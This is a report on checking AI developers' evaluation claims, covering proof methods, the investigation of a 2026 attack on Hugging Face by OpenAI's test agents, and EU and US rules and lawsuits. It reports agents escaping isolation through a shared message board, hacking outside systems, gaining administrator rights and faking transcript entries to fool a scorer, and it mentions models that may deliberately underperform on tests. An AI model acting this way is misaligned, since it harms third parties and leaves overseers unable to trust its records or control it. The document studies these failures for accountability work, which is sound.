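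The developer translates the model into a long list of small arithmetic checks. It publishes a hash of the parameters, runs the model on the test questions, and makes a proof for each answer. Anyone can then verify that a model with that hash gave those answers and add up the score. If a customer later suspects that the developer has switched models, they can demand a proof for a particular answer.

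Checking takes seconds, but making the proofs takes much longer:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check | Size of the key needed for proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds | 219 GB |

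For a language model, one output is a single token. Proving nanoGPT's one-token answers to a 500-question test would therefore take about 16 days, unless many machines shared the work. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 is 32,000 times larger. If proving time grew in proportion to size, which is only a crude guide, each token would take almost three years to prove.

The real figure could be worse. South and colleagues expect proving time to grow roughly in line with the number of arithmetic checks, but in their own results, nanoGPT needed 4.7 times as many checks as the image generator and took 20 times as long. These measurements date from early 2024, when other groups were already speeding up such proofs. In 2025, though, Schnabl and colleagues still judged this approach to be orders of magnitude slower than their own.

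South and colleagues also point out that a company could publish the hash of a secret test and prove that two models were given the same test. The company could then offer evidence, without releasing the questions, that its testing method had stayed the same.

| Method | What a successful check establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash chain | Nobody changed the logged entries after publication | Whether the entries are true and complete |
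| Commitment | The developer had written this protocol by that date | Whether it had written others too |
| Attested hardware | This model, code and set of questions gave this score, if the hardware is sound | Whether a compressed model stands in for the full one |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with this fingerprint gave these answers | Whether customers get the same model, unless the developer proves later answers too |

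None of these methods can show that the test was good. South and colleagues write that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could get a valid certificate for a score even if the answer key was faulty, the prompts were weak, or the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Tests in which an agent works for hours with outside tools would be especially hard to certify, because the proof or the sealed environment would also have to cover the tools.

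### Six days with the Hugging Face logs

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that records can be difficult to use even when they exist. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some created a shared message board.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI, over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators also had around 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all.

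Assembling the evidence took three visits. On the first, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, and later about 200 more. To check how much these covered, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and tried to find the agents that had written them. They found three. OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six. A larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

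OpenAI assembled a much fuller set of transcripts for the last visit, in mid-August. The investigators could identify the likely source of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. They conclude that their transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This is plausible but slightly stronger than the sample supports, since its 95% confidence interval starts at 94.6%. The categories in their table add up to 101 instead of 100. They may have counted one message twice because a background script sent it after the transcript had ended.

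From the fuller set, Wijk and colleagues discovered that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, and that a word the researchers had taken for a project stage was an agent's name. A report written after the second visit would have contained that mistake and missed the faked records.

The transcripts had rough start and end times but no time for each action, which created a lot of extra work for the investigators. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing available, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The investigators still couldn't be sure which agent was the first to fake a record.

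At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked command results. The agents faked them to make it look as if they had solved the exercises honestly, on the mistaken assumption that an automatic scorer would read the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out better fakes. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, because the entries were false from the start. It might have helped with the message board, which OpenAI copied only after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it. To prevent faked entries, a developer has to run its logging software where the model under test can't reach it.

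The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made several errors that took time to catch:

- One left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for deception failed to notice the faked command results.
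- A later search for faked results missed those of the agent that had founded the message board.
- A summary of one malicious action failed to make clear that it was malicious and deceptive.

According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, where it made up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have. They also didn't have time to read much of what some searches produced. They think that a careful person would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

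Future investigators could measure this weakness by planting a few known events in the transcripts and counting how many the agents find. They could also use models from different companies, which are less likely to overlook the same things.

### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its report on the same day. The report is 37 pages long and the outside investigation is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covers events from May, when agents first left each other notes, to the company's repairs after the attack. The outside investigation, by Wijk and colleagues, concentrates on 7 to 13 July and on the agents' reasoning.

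The forum post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. The outside report quotes much more, although OpenAI limited it to 30 verbatim extracts and the investigators had to paraphrase others.

The agents' reasoning matters because the two accounts of the attack differ. According to OpenAI, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, data and solutions relevant to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that many already believed their exercises were impossible. Different safeguards are needed depending on whether an agent is looking for answers or for ways to fool the scorer, and only someone with the transcripts can judge which description fits better.

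The reports don't independently confirm each other where they agree, because both rely on OpenAI's logs and OpenAI used the investigators' findings in its own analysis. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it wasn't part of their task. Hugging Face's records are better corroboration. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had found the address of one of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials.

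OpenAI's report is the better source on what the company knew and when. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, but the company resumed cyber evaluations two days later. It accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A decision like the 27 June advice needs a dated entry recording the evidence the staff had and the name of the person responsible, so that an auditor can judge whether it was reasonable at the time.

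## What the law requires developers to record and open to inspection

OpenAI decided which records the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could see. In the European Union, a regulator can now demand records from a developer, test the model itself, and fine a company that refuses. American states mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and Congress hasn't passed the bill that would add federal inspections.

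| Rule | Who it covers | Who can see the evidence | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The European Commission, on request | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | The public sees summaries, and the state receives incident reports | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
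| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Not law | $1 million per violation per day for most breaches |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | An outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026 | None |

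For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum European penalty is $600 million. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to impose the same amount.

### Europe's power to test a model

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, document their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and report serious incidents. Their technical documentation must describe how they evaluated the model, including the criteria, metrics and results. Providers must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but they don't have to publish it. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

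Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A provider can be fined for refusing access or for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

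Unlike METR, which works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation, the AI Office doesn't need an invitation. However, the Act protects the information the Office collects as confidential and doesn't require the Commission to announce a request or publish an evaluation. An inspection could therefore find a serious mistake without the public knowing, and a lack of published cases wouldn't show that the Commission had left its powers unused.

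The Act is vague about what counts as a good evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. In the report, the developer has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, though the AI Office can ask for more. Evaluations should be reproducible, meaning that the same inputs, code and conditions give consistent results. The developer also has to put as much effort into elicitation as a realistic attacker could, which addresses a serious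 gap in published system cards.

Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release, and a record of the main decisions in their risk assessment. But the chapter doesn't expressly require them to keep every transcript, so a developer could have a thorough description of a test and still be unable to regrade the test.

The chapter also calls for independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a lot for biological tests, where qualified outsiders are scarce.

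### What the states ask for

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using models internally every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

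Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A later investigator could therefore find material the developer removed from a document, but not details it never wrote down, such as how it counted refused questions.

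SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Its most useful provision for checking claims may be its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own framework. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exemption would probably cover an honest arithmetic mistake, but a company that knew its score depended on a favourable counting rule and hid the rule would be less likely to qualify.

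The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who took the same concern to METR couldn't count on this protection.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The governor then negotiated amendments that dropped this requirement and modelled the law largely on California's SB 53, which has no such duty. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

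Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Two other California bills concern who would do this kind of work. SB 813, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers or models. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way for people to report misconduct. A register would help readers identify an auditor, but it wouldn't show whether the auditor had recalculated anything.

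### Two federal audits, neither of the figures

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with their own published framework. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their protections are good enough.

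A compliance audit checks only whether the developer followed its framework. The bill requires the framework to include information on the developer's risk thresholds and how it assesses models against them, but the developer chooses the thresholds. If the framework commits the developer to running a test with refusals switched off and the developer leaves them on, the auditor should object. If the framework doesn't mention refusals, the developer can pass the audit with a score that badly understates the model's knowledge. The Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and it could use them to close gaps like this one.

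An IVO would have broader powers than an auditor. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. It would also have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. With that access, an IVO could recompute a published score, although the bill doesn't list this as a purpose of the assessment.

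The question an IVO has to answer is much harder to check than a score. Its standard is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. On a simple expected-value reading, protections are acceptable when

*p* × *L* < *B*

where *p* is the yearly probability of a catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause and *B* is the yearly benefit. If a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the limit is *p* = 1%. A model with a 1-in-200 chance per year of causing a trillion-dollar disaster would pass.

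Many people would find that result unacceptable, and an IVO couldn't reliably tell 0.5% from 2% anyway. Reactor engineers in the 1970s had failure records for their pumps and valves, but reviewers still rejected their uncertainty range as too narrow. An IVO could make a much stronger case for a judgement about whether safeguards work than for a value of *p*.

The bill's licensing rules are meant to keep IVOs honest. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. Losing the licence could end the IVO's business, which gives it a reason to be strict even though strict auditors ordinarily risk losing clients. Some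 IVOs might respond by recommending every conceivable safeguard to avoid blame.

The public would see less than the verifiers. Developers would publish a redacted version of the compliance audit. They could also redact their reports on new models, and a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security among the grounds for doing so. The bill lets the Department of Commerce set standards for justifying redactions, which neither company's voluntary arrangement with evaluators can do.

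None of this is close to becoming law. Sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other, Jay Obernolte. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

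Trahan's rewrite would reportedly add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the subject on which METR and Anthropic disagreed. The July text would block states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. Trahan's rewrite would override only less stringent state laws.

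Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying another Politico report, describes periodic evaluations by organisations that register with the Department of Commerce. Developers could pay these organisations as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The department would have to persuade a federal judge to stop a dangerous model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

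Until Congress acts, the nearest thing to a national rule is the White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator and a committee of the board. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that President Trump, when asked whether the accord was binding, said it was "morally" binding. A company that gave its auditor little material or time would face no legal penalty under the accord.

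### Lawsuits over safety assurances

A developer can also face legal action over its public statements. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes (sealed test environments) strong enough to contain them. It alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

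These safety evaluation claims are unusual because they describe the conditions of testing, not the results. They are fairly easy to check against logs. "Constant oversight" implies that somebody would notice an escape and act on it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says its monitoring tool raised alerts, but that staff let the first flagged run continue. A court may have to decide whether that counts as oversight.

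California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) rightly warns that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret because readers don't know what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, how many test runs there were, or how serious the typical case was.

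California says it asked for those details and didn't get them. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on these claims.

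The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law may suit the state better because it covers misleading statements about everyday security as well as catastrophic risk. It also lets the state sue over conduct that is unlawful under another statute, so the state could still allege violations of SB 53.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation per incident, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 for 80 incidents, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement. At that rate, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion if a million people received one. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change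 its practices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials. Comparing the two sets is a sensible way to look for deception, because it shows whether a company told customers something its engineers knew to be wrong. The agency confirmed its inquiry at the end of September without saying whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

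One advantage of lawsuits over the disclosure laws is that a court can order a company to hand over records it would never publish. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable laws like California's in place, so these suits could continue even if it passed. But they come after something has gone wrong, and judges often seal trade secrets, so the public may not see the logs even after a verdict.

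### One biological claim under each rule

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is below the biological threshold in its safety framework. The framework calls for stronger safeguards at a score of 80% on a private set of 200 questions about laboratory work, and the model scored 74%, or 148 correct answers. The developer doesn't mention in the announcement that the model refused 20 of the questions and that those were marked as wrong. The model answered the other 180 questions and got 148 of them right, or 82%.

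An inspector needs the 200 answers, the answer key and the rule for refusals to find this out.

| Rule | What an inspector could get | Could the inspector recompute the 74%? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Five random answers at first, then more answers and access to the model on request | Yes, if the developer kept the answers |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A published summary of the result | Not from the summary, though a state investigation could demand the answers |
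| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Evidence that the developer followed its framework | Only if the audit extends to the answers |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Unredacted records | Yes, if the IVO chooses to |
| White House Accord | What the developer agrees to show | Only with its consent |
| California's suit or the FTC inquiry | Records relevant to the alleged deception | Yes, if the biological claim is part of the case |

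Even in Europe, the standard report might not reveal the problem. The chance that five random answers include at least one of the 20 refusals is

1 − C(180, 5) / C(200, 5) ≈ 0.41

so the AI Office would more often than not see five ordinary answers and have no reason to ask about refusals. It would need 27 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. Asking every developer for the number of refusals would be cheaper and would always work.

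Recomputing the score as 82% wouldn't settle whether the model is above the 80% threshold, because the 20 refused questions may have been the hardest. If the model would have answered fewer than 12 of them correctly, its true score is still below 80%. To find out, someone has to ask those questions again with the refusals switched off. Of the rules already in force, only the AI Act expressly empowers a regulator to run such a test, and it doesn't specify whether the access the regulator can demand includes a version of the model without refusals.
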